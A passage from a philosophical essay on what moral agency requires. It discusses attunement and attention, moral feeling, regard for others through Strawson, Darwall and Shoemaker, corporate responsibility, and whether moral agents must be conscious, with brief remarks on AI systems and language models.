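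McDowell and Herman say little about what noticing is. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wayne Wu argues that many claims about moral perception are better understood as claims about attention. The second diner may have seen the guest's face clearly but not attended to it. Wu defines attunement as a readiness to attend to something, and he treats this readiness as a bias in the agent's psychology. Doctors, for example, are ready to pick up the gist of a patient's condition because they know how health and disease work. Wu thinks that practically wise people are similarly ready to pick up the moral gist of a situation.

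Wu also argues that nobody can act on a reason without attending to it. Put together with his other work on attention, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. You can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. Suppose you visit an aunt who is both lonely and rich. Donald Davidson argued that what makes it true that you went because she is lonely is that this reason caused your visit.
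2. There are always many things you could respond to and many ways you could respond. To act, your mind has to select something to guide what you do, as Wu explains in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a blog post about his book. If you act on your aunt's loneliness, that is what your mind selects.
3. Selecting something to guide a response is a way of attending to it.
4. So if you act on your aunt's loneliness, you attend to it.

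Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, argues that the third step matches both how ordinary people experience attention and how scientists study it, which is a reason to think it isn't just a definition chosen to get the right result. He also needs only the weak claim that selecting something for action is enough for attending to it, so the argument would still work if there were other kinds of attention.

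The second step seems more doubtful. A reason might cause an action without guiding it at the time. If you decided years ago to visit your aunt every Sunday because she is lonely, you might now set out each week thinking only about the traffic. Her loneliness still seems to be why you go. Wu could say that you attended to it when you formed the habit, or that it still guides you without your being aware of it. Both answers are reasonable, but either one weakens the conclusion, which no longer requires you to have her loneliness in mind when you leave the house.

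Nobody can simply decide to notice something, so there is also the question of whether it is fair to blame the second diner. Sophie Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, imagines a blind date on which you are so taken with your date's looks that you don't notice them being horrendously rude to the waiter. People would criticise you for this. One explanation is that you trained yourself badly. The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people shape what they see through small acts of attention that go on all the time.

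Archer agrees that people have this indirect kind of control, but she thinks you are being criticised for not noticing, rather than for failing to practise. She compares noticing to believing. You can't decide to believe something either, but you are still answerable for your beliefs because they are your assessment of what is true. Similarly, what stands out to you on the date is your assessment of what matters there, and it comes from your wider outlook on what matters.

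This would help with Judie, who hired the less qualified candidate, because we would no longer need to find an earlier moment of carelessness. We would ask what her failure to notice the better résumé shows about her. But people also miss things because they are exhausted, and everyone notices a siren whatever their values are. Archer means the view to cover only cases like the date, and it isn't always easy to tell which cases those are. A nurse at the end of a double shift may fail to notice that a patient is frightened because of what matters to her, or only because she is tired.

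If Archer is right, noticing and mattering are more closely connected than they seem. Helm would agree, since he thinks that caring about something requires noticing what happens to it. But neither shows that people who notice what matters to them will also notice what matters morally.

### The agent is moved by what it notices

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, illustrates his optimism about trained intuition with an invented defence attorney in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she abandons her usual detached, meticulous style, looks each juror in the eye and speaks from the heart, and she wins the case. Greene (2017) points out in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that her habit was the detached style, which the jurors found cold, so she isn't acting on reflex. She goes back and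 forth between conscious reasoning and feelings that she can't fully explain but that reflect what she has learned from long experience.

The example of the attorney shows how intuition can guide someone intelligently without her first working out why. It is less clear that the example shows anything about morality, because she is responding to the mood of a jury, and an attorney who knew her client was guilty could use the same skill to get him acquitted.

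In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and that stealing is wrong. Many readers want to give him moral credit for helping. Himma's account has trouble explaining why, because Huck's flawed knowledge of right and wrong counts against helping Jim. Yet if Huck did the right thing by accident, he wouldn't deserve any credit.

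Nomy Arpaly answers that Huck responds to the features of the situation that make it right to help Jim, and that he cares about them for their own sake. He doesn't have to think of them as moral reasons. M. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, thinks this isn't enough, and argues the point using two members of a feuding family. Juliet sees her cousin Tybalt punch Benvolio, who is from the rival family. Benvolio's pain disturbs her, and she tries to get Tybalt to stop, although she can explain her reaction only by saying that she must be a softie. Silas, another cousin, is a psychopath in the philosophers' sense of someone numb to moral considerations (Coetsee doesn't mean a real diagnosis). He wants the pain to stop too, but only because he has a fetish about pain, like someone who feels the need to pop every purple balloon he sees.

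Silas cares about Benvolio's pain for its own sake, and the pain is a moral reason to stop Tybalt. On Arpaly's account, he therefore seems to respond to a moral reason just as well as Juliet does, and that can't be right. Coetsee argues that reacting reliably to wrongdoing wouldn't be enough either. Silas might have a mental state that evolved to occur whenever he saw a murder, a theft or an assault, but that state might only unsettle him.

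Coetsee thinks that Silas lacks a kind of experience that Juliet has. Juliet feels Benvolio's pain as directing her, with a particular authority, to help him. Coetsee compares her to a young jazz pianist who hears one chord as leading to the next without any beliefs about aesthetic reasons. Huck may experience Jim's situation this way, whatever he believes about stealing.

Coetsee tries to rule out the obvious alternative, that Juliet and Silas differ in what they are disposed to do, by imagining that the sight of someone in pain makes Silas feel itchy and that he helps in order to stop the itch. He is as quick to help as Juliet and attends to all the same details. But this version of Silas still isn't disposed to act as Juliet is. If you offered him a cream for the itch, he would presumably take it and leave without helping Benvolio, and Juliet wouldn't.

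Coetsee also describes a Silas who has *all* of a normal person's dispositions but the wrong feelings, such as titillation where others feel moral admiration. This Silas would turn down the cream, and he would keep helping people for as long as they were in pain, even when it required some sacrifice. It is much less obvious that he fails to appreciate moral reasons, and some people will think he just has a strange inner life. So the case for requiring a special feeling weakens as Silas's dispositions become more like a normal person's. If Coetsee is still right that the feeling is necessary, then attunement requires consciousness, which many philosophers already think moral agency requires.

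Sceptics can also deny that Huck is responding to moral reasons. In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described him as someone whose sympathy overrides a bad morality. On that reading, Huck is lucky that his feelings are better than his principles. But the same could be said of Juliet, and her sympathy responds to someone's pain, which is exactly why Tybalt ought to stop. So her sympathy isn't a random impulse that happens to do some good.

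### Rules do not pick out their own occasions

Huck shows at most that attunement can sometimes do what moral beliefs fail to do. That doesn't make it necessary, since somebody with better beliefs might get by without it. The best argument that every moral agent needs it is about rules:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons in situations that nobody has sorted out for it in advance.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must pick out the facts that provide it from everything else that is going on.
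3. Rules can't do this for the agent. A rule against humiliating people applies to a joke only once someone sees that the joke is humiliating. We could add a rule for identifying humiliation, but then someone would have to see when *that* rule applies.
4. So a moral agent needs a readiness to pick out such facts that doesn't consist in applying a further rule.
5. This readiness is attunement, so a moral agent must be attuned.

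McDowell supports the third premise by arguing that no list of rules captures what a kind person knows. Even the best generalisations about how to behave sometimes fail, and a kind person can tell when they do.

Early artificial intelligence suggests that an agent could not do without this attunement by checking every fact about its situation against every rule it knows. Finding the moral point of a dinner party that way would take far too long. In the interview, Haugeland discusses the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translation program has to work out whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen. It could store the sizes of all three objects, but it would also have to know that size is what matters here. If it tried combinations of facts until one settled the question, there would be far too many to try. Context can also change the answer. If the previous sentence was "They never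 found the microfilm", the box might be small enough to fit in a fountain pen. Researchers struggled with this problem for at least a generation, with results that Haugeland calls dismal.

Another objection is that other people can notice what matters on an agent's behalf. Suppose the second diner's sister kicks him under the table and nods towards the guest. He sees what is wrong, feels bad and changes the subject. He has acted for a moral reason, but only his sister had the readiness to notice it unprompted. This seems right, and it shows that an agent needn't be attuned to everything it acts on. But he still had to realise that the kick was about the guest and not about his table manners. An agent with no readiness of its own would need someone to explain every hint, and would need further help to understand each explanation.

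The argument therefore seems sound, but it supports only the claim about noticing. Nothing in the premises requires the agent to care about anything, or to be moved by what it picks out on any particular occasion. Language models now deal with sentences like the one about the pen without searching through every combination of facts, and if Lemelin is right, they do it without caring. (Researchers have also begun to test how well these models pick out the moral features of a situation.)

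A defender might reply that something has to set an agent's readiness, and that this is what the agent cares about. This is largely true of people, who notice mud on the floor because they care about the floor. But that may just be how readiness comes about in humans, and Wu traces his doctors' readiness to what they know, which suggests another source. A doctor who has stopped caring about patients may still be the first to see that one of them is ill.

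### Mistaken and cruel agents

Tybalt is attuned to insults to his family's honour. He notices them at once and acts on them without hesitation. His emotions probably even form the pattern that Helm describes. He is furious when someone slights his family, anxious before a fight and relieved when his family wins.

Vierkant raises a similar problem for Helm. In Helm's examples, people whose emotions conflict with their judgments always end up correcting whichever is intuitively mistaken. But Helm's theory only requires them to make the two cohere, and they could do that just as well by settling on values that everyone else finds awful.

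Still, Tybalt is a moral agent, since we blame him for the punch. If moral agency required accurate attunement, there could be no bad moral agents. A more sensible requirement is that the agent must get some things right and be able to learn. In a summary of his later work, Helm writes that people are moral agents partly because they can contest values and so discover which ones are worth having. Tybalt meets this standard if Juliet could eventually get him to see Benvolio's pain as a reason to stop. We would still have to decide how much of his outlook could be beyond correction before he stopped being a moral agent. Fischer and Ravizza had the same difficulty with Tony and his blind spot, and requiring attunement doesn't make it easier to resolve.

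Another problem is that if attunement is just noticing, a cruel person can have plenty of it. A skilled bully knows exactly which remark will hurt, and may notice a guest's embarrassment sooner than a kind person would.

McDowell's comparison with perception suggests the reply that the bully doesn't see what the kind person sees. To see the guest's humiliation properly is to see it as a reason to stop, and the bully sees it as entertainment. This may be true, but if the bully can't see the reason, and seeing such reasons is part of being a moral agent, then we will have to excuse him. His excuse will also get stronger as he gets better at ignoring other people's suffering.

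It is more plausible that the bully is attuned. He is a moral agent partly because he knows what he is doing to people, and that knowledge also makes his remarks worse than a merely tactless person's. On this view, attunement makes people open to blame as well as praise, but something else makes them good.

This rules out the claim that moral agents must always be moved by what they notice. If they had to be, the bully wouldn't be a moral agent, and neither would anyone else on the occasions when they see that they should help and don't. At most, a moral agent needs the *ability* to be moved. It is hard to show that the bully has this ability if he never uses it, although we might become more confident if he were gentle with his own children. Some philosophers would also require him to have some concern for other people.

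### Lucky training

Greene agrees with Railton that good intuitions can be intelligent products of learning, and thinks that they differ mainly in emphasis. His criticism is that a learner needs both good information and a good trainer, meaning feedback that reflects the right values. He illustrates both needs with fishing. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do fine in the Mediterranean but will struggle with ice fishing in Manitoba. A novice also needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching.

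Greene thinks that moral intuitions are fairly reliable in everyday life within a group, where people get plenty of practice at cooperating. He trusts them much less in disagreements between groups, because each group trains its members to favour its own side. He also distrusts them in strange cases that ordinary experience doesn't prepare anyone for, such as the thought experiment in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge. You can override your horror at the thought of pushing him, but you can't make it go away, even though the learning that produced it may have been flexible.

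Railton is more optimistic, even about odd cases such as Haidt's story of a brother and sister who have sex once, using several forms of birth control, and come to no harm. Railton replies that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and that people who condemn them may be picking up on this even if they can't put it into words. This is a reasonable defence of the intuition, but it doesn't show that the risk produces it, since people who had only learned to find incest disgusting would also condemn the siblings.

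Most of this concerns whether intuitions are reliable, and an agent with unreliable intuitions can still be a moral agent. But Greene also suggests that people can sometimes manage without intuitions. For example, someone trying a new kind of fishing can set an explicit goal and work out which methods are likely to achieve it. If people could do this throughout morality, attunement would be convenient for a moral agent but not necessary.

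They probably could not. The angler stops to think because she knows she is doing something new, but Tybalt has no idea that his training is inadequate here, so he never thinks to set it aside. To replace an intuition with reasoning, you first have to notice that something is off about the situation or your reaction to it. Then you have to work out which facts bear on your goal, which brings back the problem of relevance. Greene is probably right that explicit reasoning can correct attunement, sometimes drastically, but this does not mean that reasoning can do without it.

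Letting moral agency depend on training is also uncomfortable, because nobody chooses their own training. Herman begins her lectures with this problem. Upbringing largely determines what people are like as moral agents, parents pass on their own damage, and some of the values children absorb come from unjust institutions. People reach adulthood with faults they didn't choose, and others hold them responsible anyway.

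Luck is as much a problem for Himma's account as for attunement, because Himma requires moral agents to be able to tell right from wrong, and nobody chooses whether they learn to do that. Herman's comparison with literacy offers some reassurance. A child depends on adults to teach her to read, but once she can read, she can pick up books her teachers would never have given her. Similarly, Huck grew up among people who taught him that helping Jim was theft, but he still noticed that Jim mattered.

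## The view that a moral agent must have regard for others

Huck noticed that another person mattered, and some philosophers think a moral agent needs this kind of awareness. The bully is attuned to people too, but he doesn't treat their pain as a reason to stop. On this view, a moral agent must at least be capable of treating others' pain as such a reason. It must be capable of *other-regard*, which means having attitudes toward others as beings whose interests or claims count for their own sake.

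Attitudes toward others have what philosophers call intentionality, which means that they are about something, as your fear of a snake is about the snake. This is different from intending to do something. But a thought can be about other people without showing any regard for them. For example, a burglar may think about a family only to work out when they will be on holiday.

### Standing on a stranger's foot

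Suppose you are standing on a stranger's foot in a crowded train. Taking full account of the stranger involves three steps:

1. *Point of view*: you represent the stranger as someone who has a view of the situation and whom your weight is hurting, not as an uneven bit of floor.
2. *Concern*: you care about the stranger's pain for the stranger's sake, and not just because a scene would embarrass you.
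3. *Claim*: you recognise that the stranger can demand that you move, and can complain if you don't.

A pickpocket who deliberately treads on a stranger's foot must know that it hurts, because he is counting on the pain to distract the stranger from the theft. Knowing this is only the first step toward having regard for the stranger. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, points out that people can work out what others want purely in order to exploit them, and that even psychopaths can do this.

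Small children can care about others without understanding that others have claims on them. In *Marginal Agents*, Packard (2023) imagines a two-year-old, Amanda, who shares her toys because she cares about her friends and knows that sharing will make them happy. Semler's toddler, by contrast, shared only to get playmates. Amanda doesn't yet understand that she owes anybody anything. If she stood on someone's foot and he cried out, she might move because she felt sorry for him, without knowing that he was entitled to have her move.

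"Regard for others" might mean concern for other people or recognition of their claims, and defenders of the criterion disagree about which of these a moral agent needs. A person can recognise a claim without feeling concern. For example, a tired commuter who is standing on a stranger's foot may feel nothing for the stranger and still move, because the stranger has a claim not to be stepped on.

### The will behind the act

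P. F. Strawson gave the most influential argument for connecting responsibility with regard in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". He starts from how much people care about one another's attitudes, apart from any effects those attitudes have. In his example, which Pamela Hieronymi quotes in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), someone treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much if he did it by accident while trying to help you as if he did it in contemptuous disregard of you, but you would normally resent only the second. You are reacting to the quality of his will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards you that his action shows.

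Strawson called responses such as gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings, forgiveness and guilt *reactive attitudes*. He thought they reflect a demand for some degree of good will, and that friends demand more of it from each other than passengers on a train do.

You may stop resenting a man who stepped on your hand because he has what Wallace would call an excuse. Perhaps somebody pushed him, or he didn't see your hand. Hieronymi sums up these cases with the phrase "the will was not ill". If you learn instead that he is severely deranged, he has an exemption. You are then likely to stop regarding him as a participant in ordinary relationships, at least for the time being, and to think about how to manage or treat him. Strawson called this the objective attitude.

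Many of Strawson's readers have drawn a conclusion about moral agents from this:

1. When we hold people responsible, we are responding to the good will, ill will or indifference in what they do.
2. An action can show these attitudes only if the agent is capable of them.
3. So only a being that is capable of them can be a full participant in our practice of holding one another responsible.

Indifference complicates the second premise. A patch of ice has no concern for you, but it doesn't slight you when you slip. Indifference is a slight only when it comes from someone who could have taken you into account. The argument therefore requires only the capacity for regard, so it doesn't excuse a pickpocket who could consider his victims but doesn't.

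A being can also be capable of good or ill will without being a full participant. A dog can be affectionate or hostile, and it may hurt your feelings if your own dog growls at you, but you don't hold the dog to account. Beglin's doctoral dissertation, *Taking Each Other Seriously* (2018), argues that Strawson explained what we care about when we hold someone responsible but overlooked that we can care about the same thing in different ways. In Beglin's view, we give a responsible person's outlook on what matters a kind of authority, so that it can challenge our own. If a colleague talks over you at every meeting, he implies that your opinions aren't worth hearing, and you may want to dispute this or wonder whether he is right, which you wouldn't do if a dog growled at you.

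Beglin tentatively suggests that a participant of this kind must be able to act on its own view of what is good, understand what matters in the situation and apply that understanding, and think of itself as one participant among others. The last capacity is a form of regard for others, but it is closer to recognising claims than to concern. Amanda has plenty of good will but is still not a participant in Beglin's sense.

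### A claim is a different kind of reason

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Darwall explains what recognising someone's claim adds to concern for them by comparing two ways of getting a person to take his foot off yours.

You could get someone to see that you are in pain and to sympathise. You might not need to speak, since a whimper could be enough. He would then want your pain to stop because it is a bad thing. This gives him what philosophers call an *agent-neutral* reason, one that applies to anybody who can help, and he happens to be very well placed to help.

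Or you could demand that he move. This gives him a reason to move as the person standing on you. He can accept the reason only if he also accepts that you have the authority to make the demand and grounds for complaint if he ignores it. Darwall calls this a *second-personal* reason because it depends on what one person can address to another as "you".

The two reasons can support different actions. Suppose the man could block the aisle by staying on your foot, and so prevent two other people from getting their feet trodden on. If only the badness of pain mattered, he would have a reason to stay. But Darwall says that your claim isn't addressed to him as someone who can improve a bad state of the world, even when the bad state is people causing each other pain.

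A claim differs from even a very strict rule because someone has standing to demand that it be met. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet and treats this rule as giving him the weightiest possible reason, but who denies that he answers to anyone for following it, even to God. Darwall thinks this man respects the rule without respecting the people whose feet he avoids. Nobody has standing to enforce some other requirements either. For example, you are required not to contradict what follows from things you know, but strangers have no standing to demand that you stop reasoning badly on your own time.

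Darwall defines four ideas in terms of one another: the authority to make demands, a valid demand, being responsible *to* someone, and a second-personal reason. He thinks you can't derive any of them from premises that don't already include at least one. If he is right, facts about how much it hurts a stranger when you step on their foot can't by themselves establish the stranger's right to complain.

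This limits who can be a moral agent. You can sensibly think that somebody has a reason to take her medicine even if she could never see it for herself, but it makes little sense to hold a man answerable for staying on your foot if he couldn't appreciate the reason to move even after you pointed it out. In her commentary on the book, *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Korsgaard writes that when you make a demand, you suppose both that you have the authority to bind the other person and that he will take your demand as giving him a reason.

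Darwall argues that this holds even between unequals. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups has an authority that the private lacks. But if she would blame him for disobeying, and not merely make him suffer for it, she must think he can see for himself that he would be to blame. So he must be able to make the demand of himself. Darwall calls the abilities involved *second-personal competence*. They are a fairly precise version of the criterion, and they don't require warmth.

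Darwall describes an agent without this competence. His "naïve practical reasoner" acts on the value of outcomes and never makes or acknowledges a claim. He thinks such an agent would be missing reasons that the rest of us can see. A review of his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* asks why it isn't just a different form of agent, as a red oak isn't defective for failing to walk around. This is a good question about whether the naïve reasoner is making a mistake, but it does less damage to the criterion, because an agent that can't understand a complaint is a poor candidate for being answerable, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The naïve reasoner could still relieve a stranger's pain because pain is bad, though, and that looks like acting for a moral reason. So it may be able to act for moral reasons without being answerable, when a moral agent is supposed to do both.

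### Three kinds of responsibility

In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker argues that asking whether someone is responsible means asking three different questions. He draws on cases of people most of us feel ambivalent about, because some of our usual responses to wrongdoing seem to fit them and others don't. He sorts these responses into three groups, each depending on a different capacity.

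| Kind of responsibility | What people respond to | Typical responses | Capacity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Caring about things or being committed to them |
| Answerability | Judgement | Pride and regret, approval and disapproval | Judging the worth of reasons for and against |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | Empathy with other people's interests and feelings |

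A person can have one of these capacities without the others. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may find it hard to compare abstract reasons but feel other people's hurt as keenly as anyone. It would make more sense to ask her to feel what she has done than to criticise her reasoning. People with certain kinds of depression often act in ways that don't reflect what they care about, even when they have plenty of empathy. If Marcia had this kind of depression and left you at the airport, you could reasonably be angry with her without thinking less of her character.

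Only accountability requires regard for others, which comes in two forms. In the *evaluative* form, you come to see facts about another person's interests as possible reasons for you. In the *emotional* form, you come to feel what the other person feels along with them. Shoemaker explains the evaluative form by describing a party at which the music is still loud after midnight and the neighbour can't sleep. The host might leave it on for any of three reasons:

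- He dislikes her, and the thought that she is awake makes him want to leave it on.
- He sees that he has a reason to turn it down, but he is having such a good time that he gives it too little weight.
- He is having so much fun that her sleep doesn't occur to him.

The first two hosts judge badly, while the third makes no judgement about her at all, yet she could fairly be angry with him too. He lacks what Shoemaker calls "reasonish" regard, since he doesn't even see the facts about her as possible reasons. Shoemaker argues that you can't produce this regard by willing it or by deciding that it would be good to have. He compares the host to a man from a family of duck hunters who is shown a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The man can see only the duck, even if his grade depends on seeing the rabbit.

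Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, disagrees that there are three kinds of responsibility and defends a single account. She holds that we are responsible for whatever reflects, or ought to reflect, our judgements about what is worth caring about. Forgetting a friend's birthday counts against you because it suggests that you value the friend less than you claim to. The host's obliviousness would likewise suggest that he thinks his neighbour matters little, which is similar to what Archer said about the date who doesn't notice rudeness to a waiter.

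Shoemaker replies that how things strike us can vary independently of our judgements and persist despite them. This seems true of the host, who may sincerely believe that neighbours matter and be mortified in the morning. But Smith could treat this as a conflict between the host's judgement and his behaviour, for which the host is still open to criticism. The two disagree about how many capacities there are, but neither gives grounds for thinking that a host who could *never* count a neighbour's sleep as a reason would be accountable to her.

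### Duty without fellow feeling

Kant describes a man whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others, but who still helps people in need because he thinks it is his duty. This man is a moral agent, so moral agency does not require regard for others if that means having warm feelings towards them.

Defenders can reply that the man has regard without the feelings. Kant thought morality requires us to treat people as ends in themselves, so someone who helps from duty gives other people's needs weight for their own sake. He recognises that they have a point of view and a claim on him. Like the tired commuter, he meets Darwall's version of the criterion.

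This reply doesn't cover everyone who acts from duty. The man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet also acts on principle, but he has no regard for anybody. If he merely has an odd theory about morality, he poses no problem for the view. When a stranger shouts at him to move, he will understand what the stranger is doing, whatever he says about it afterwards, so he has second-personal competence and is mistaken about himself.

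Suppose instead that he can't grasp the idea of answering to someone. He could learn to apologise whenever he trod on a foot, but for him this would be just another rule, like keeping to the left. He would be safe to sit next to, but you could still be right to think that he wasn't answerable to you. Using Semler's distinction, we could describe him as an agent whose acts can be wrong but who isn't responsible for them. Darwall can't accept this description, because he thinks that anyone morally obligated to do something must be responsible to someone for doing it. This view also makes it hard for him to account for Lennie, whom Semler describes in the same way. It seems better to keep Darwall's account of answerability but give up the claim that wrongdoing requires it.

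### An agent with nobody else to wrong

A different kind of agent might be an intelligent being that has always lived alone on its planet. It protects a cave of crystals because it believes that beautiful things ought to survive, and it practises difficult mathematics because it thinks it has a duty to itself not to waste its talents. Its duties, if it has any, are to itself and to impersonal values. Such a being seems possible, and it seems to take morality seriously despite having no dealings with others.

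Darwall explains duties to oneself by saying that moral obligations are demands of the moral community, which you make of yourself as one of its members. The reviewer of *The Second-Person Standpoint* doubts that this makes sense in every case. Aristotle thought that people speak of doing injustice to themselves only by metaphor, and the same may be true of making demands on yourself. It also isn't clear what sort of "we" could make such demands. Three people who happen to be out in the same snowstorm are a "we", but not one that can demand anything. Two people playing patty-cake are a different kind of "we", because they can play only if each thinks of the game as something they are doing together. The being in the cave has no one to form either kind of "we" with.

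Darwall could say that the being has good reasons to look after its crystals but no moral obligations. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, he says that he is describing the "modern" concept of morality, which consists of duties that bind every moral agent and for which agents are answerable. This is consistent, but it partly settles the question by definition. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to smash the crystals, even though nobody would ever see them, is unlikely to be persuaded by being told that the word "wrong" doesn't apply.

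Whether the being could be a counterexample depends on whether it could come to understand a visitor's complaint after stepping on the visitor's foot. If it could, it already had the capacity for regard but had never had an occasion to use it, so it isn't a counterexample. If it could never understand, the visitor might still ask why it protects one crystal and not another, and might criticise the answer. In Shoemaker's terms, it would be answerable but not accountable. It would still be acting on principles that it takes seriously, so anyone who counts impersonal values as part of morality should accept that it acts for moral reasons. An agent therefore needs regard for others if it is to be answerable *to* them, but nothing here shows that it needs such regard to act for every sort of moral reason.

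### Loving only a few people

Regard for others may not be enough to make something a moral agent. A gangster might adore his daughter, notice her unhappiness before anyone else does, and be willing to die to protect her for her own sake, yet cheerfully rob other families to pay for her school. His love is entirely other-regarding, but it is less clear that it has anything to do with morality.

One reply is that love gives people moral reasons, which Haksar's example of the affectionate rescuers supports. But this reply applies to only part of the gangster's life. When he robs a family, his motive is concern for his daughter, and if she were the only person who could ever matter to him, it would be hard to see him as recognising anything wrong with the robbery.

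Strawson's account suggests a better reply. He distinguished resentment on your own behalf from indignation on behalf of others and from guilt about what you do yourself. The Open University's teaching material on the essay explains that the three occur together because people share a human nature and live in communities. Strawson thought that someone who had only the personal attitudes, and never felt anything on behalf of others, would be a kind of "moral solipsist". The gangster isn't quite that, because he would be outraged if somebody robbed his daughter, but his regard extends at most to his family. The reply requires that regard can extend to people outside that circle.

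A person can develop regard for others gradually and with help, starting from love for a particular person. In earlier work that Packard summarises, Shoemaker argued that people with mild intellectual disabilities often can't recognise the moral reasons that strangers give them, but can recognise those of someone they love, such as a caregiver. On this account, they can then understand strangers by treating the caregiver as a representative.

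The gangster can probably also recognize claims made by people he doesn't care about. When another father begs him not to hurt his child, he understands what the man is asking, which is part of what makes his refusal so terrible. If he really couldn't see another person's child as having any claim on him, he would be devoted and dangerous, but it would be much harder to count him as accountable to that father. The reply therefore adds a condition that concern alone doesn't meet, because concern is for particular people, while anyone whose foot you are standing on can demand that you move.

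### Whether regard must be felt

The philosopher Michael McKenna doubts that an agent could have regard for others without feeling anything. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) explains that McKenna thinks of blame as part of a conversation in which people express emotions and understand them for what they are. On this view, an agent must be able to resent to be a proper target of resentment. McKenna is therefore extremely sceptical that a corporation, as opposed to the people in it, could be morally responsible.

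Shoemaker lived in New Orleans in 2010, when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. People were furious, but they couldn't find anything to be furious at. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that corporations can have everything about these emotions that matters for responsibility. Guilt, for example, involves believing that you did wrong, attending to what you did, being motivated to change, and thinking that these responses are appropriate. A company could have the equivalent of each. It couldn't feel the pain of guilt, but Björnsson and Hess think this pain matters only because it helps people see what is right and moves them to do it.

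Shoemaker objects that this leaves out remorse. Studies have found that sincere remorse is the best predictor of forgiveness. If you broke a promise to help a friend move house, an apology and compensation wouldn't satisfy her once she discovered that you felt nothing. She would want you to see what you did from her side and be pained by it. A corporation can't do that, so Shoemaker concludes that it can be answerable but not accountable. People can properly protest against BP's decisions, but there is no point in demanding that BP feel their loss.

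Björnsson imagines a version of BP that has no emotions but does everything else one could want from a wrongdoer. It writes to the people it has harmed, investigates itself with outside experts, and holds regular meetings about what it could have done differently, and it isn't doing this just to be left alone. Shoemaker answers that a person might still wonder whether BP was sincere, and that nothing about a being without emotions could settle the question. But he concedes that sincerity may be what people are really after, and that remorse may be only the way humans show it. If a company had to respond to its own wrongdoing automatically, in ways that seriously harmed its own interests, he thinks that might be enough for some degree of accountability.

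The concession seems right, and it weakens the case for requiring feeling. We may want more from people who have wronged us than they need in order to be responsible. Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, raises a related problem for Shoemaker's view that the purpose of anger is to make a wrongdoer take up your perspective and appreciate the havoc he has caused. People are also angry with committed Mafiosi who will never listen, and with the dead, who can't. Shoemaker could say that the Mafioso still has a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead once had it. Talbert suspects that some anger is just a response to cruel treatment by another intelligent being, whether or not that being could ever take part in a moral conversation. If so, being a proper target of anger doesn't always require empathy.

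*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that regard need not be felt. It asks whether AI systems that experience nothing could have the attachments to others that John Rawls included in the capacity for a conception of the good. In humans, taking others to matter usually involves emotion. But a system's view of what is valuable could include other people's well-being for its own sake, and *Artificial Persons* holds that this would be enough for such attachments. It would also be enough for the kind of concern Kant's grieving man has, provided that the view guides what the system does.

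If regard can be a pattern of judgement, the pattern has to include more than opinions, since the oblivious host may have excellent opinions about neighbours. Cullity's *Stupid Goodness* describes kind people who are sensitive to what will embarrass someone but couldn't explain why one remark would do it and another wouldn't. Cullity argues that they can still be responding to reasons, so long as they are sensitive to the relevant facts, treat them as reasons in some sense, and don't act on them by accident. A being with regard for others would have to respond to their interests in this way reliably, including when doing so requires sacrifice and nobody is watching, and take their complaints seriously when it failed.

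Cullity also finds it natural to say that moral emotions *are* our experience of being struck by moral reasons, and notes that this encourages the view that moral competence depends on emotion. The description fits humans, but it leaves open whether something else could recognise the same reasons without the experience. Kant's grieving man suggests that even humans can sometimes do this, although he presumably learned what suffering is by having feelings.

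Feeling matters more in close relationships. Shoemaker describes Ayisha, whose boss asked only the men at a meeting for their opinions. When she tells her husband Rahul, he starts planning an angry email and a list of demands. She wants him to appreciate what it was like to sit there, not to make a plan, but he asks how that would solve anything. Ayisha has a fair complaint about Rahul as a husband, but it would be very strange to conclude that he is any less of a moral agent, because he treats the injustice to her as a reason to act, and to act for her sake.

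## The view that a moral agent must be conscious

Kant's grieving man has at least had feelings in the past, but philosophers have also imagined a creature that has never had any. This creature, which they call a *zombie*, is physically identical to a human being and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. When it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. Many philosophers think a zombie couldn't be a moral agent however well it behaved, because a moral agent must be conscious.

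Defenders of this view mean that a moral agent must be *phenomenally* conscious, or have experiences that feel like something to it. A zombie lacks such experiences but has what philosophers call access consciousness, because information in its mind is available for memory and reasoning. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness, so the dispute is only about experience. Some defenders specifically require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient.

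Requiring moral agents to be conscious still allows that they sometimes act without awareness, as when a driver brakes before thinking about it. Semler therefore distinguishes whether a being must be conscious to have the capacity for moral agency from whether consciousness must play a part every time it exercises that capacity. The philosopher Maureen Sie holds roughly that people can be responsible for some things they do without awareness, but that only a conscious being can be responsible for anything. Semler makes the much stronger claim that even the capacity doesn't require consciousness, which the example of the driver can't establish.

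### What feeling might add

Himma argues that a moral agent must be conscious because it must be able to deliberate and understand. He thinks that free choice involves deliberating, that knowing right from wrong involves understanding, and that nothing can deliberate or understand without being conscious. This won't persuade many doubters, because anyone who thinks a zombie could be a moral agent will also think it could deliberate.

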